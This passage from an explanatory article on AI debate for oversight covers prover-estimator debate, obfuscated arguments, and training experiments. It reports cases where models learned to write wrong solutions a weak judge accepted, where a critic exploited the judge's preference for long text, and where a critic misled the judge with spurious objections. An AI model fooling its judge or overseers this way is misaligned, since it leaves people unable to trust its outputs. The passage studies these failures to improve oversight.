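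In the example of the 66 studies, if the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the studies that Alice counts in its favour must be wrong, so a randomly chosen one is wrong about a quarter of the time. With three such levels, one debate has about a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice, and about 190 debates have a 95% chance. The full tree has almost a million claims at the bottom. Bob doesn't need an opinion about which subclaims are false, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

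Random checks work here because the argument can be wrong only if it has many flaws. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgements are its only source of information about the claims. For an argument with 100 essential steps, a checker that is right 95% of the time, whether the argument is sound or not, needs at least 90 judgements, which is almost as many as checking every step.

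The limit would not apply if Bob had some other way to find the flaw. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters understand a subject well enough to know where a flaw would be. An expert in the relevant mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but that expertise doesn't help anyone factor RSA-2048.

### Experiments with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe what they call the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as Alice and Bob, and stronger models as the judge, on questions about long passages of text.

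Neither side clearly learned its role. In the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Bob's estimates stayed near 50% at every level even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that it isn't merely a matter of scale. The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The models were weak, training the largest for 120 rounds took four days, and the debates were too shallow for much obfuscation. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they didn't test obfuscation.

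Simpler forms of debate have done better. In 2024 *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first evidence that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Showing the judge a short critique as well kept its verdicts reliable for much longer.

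Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critique and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then fell without the critique but held up with it. On tasks with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

These gains depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

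*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals made no difference. This suggests that the judge gained mainly from hearing a better-informed opinion, rather than from following the dispute to a specific flaw. An obfuscating Alice would be harder to deal with, because a judge who can't follow the dispute can't tell an honest critic from one who calls every argument flawed.

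The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment read a complete solution rather than a tree of subclaims, so the experiment doesn't test whether debate can find a flaw in an argument too long to read. Prover-estimator debate remains mainly theoretical, and the only reported attempt to train models with it failed before obfuscation could become an issue.

Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too limited to detect obfuscated arguments, and wants datasets designed to reveal them. The recipe from formal logic could supply such datasets, because it produces arguments with exactly one false claim. Researchers could choose statements whose truth value they know but the models can't work out, then check whether the judge still reaches the right verdict. Barnes would want a protocol to get the right answer very reliably in such tests, not just beat a baseline by a statistically significant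 margin.
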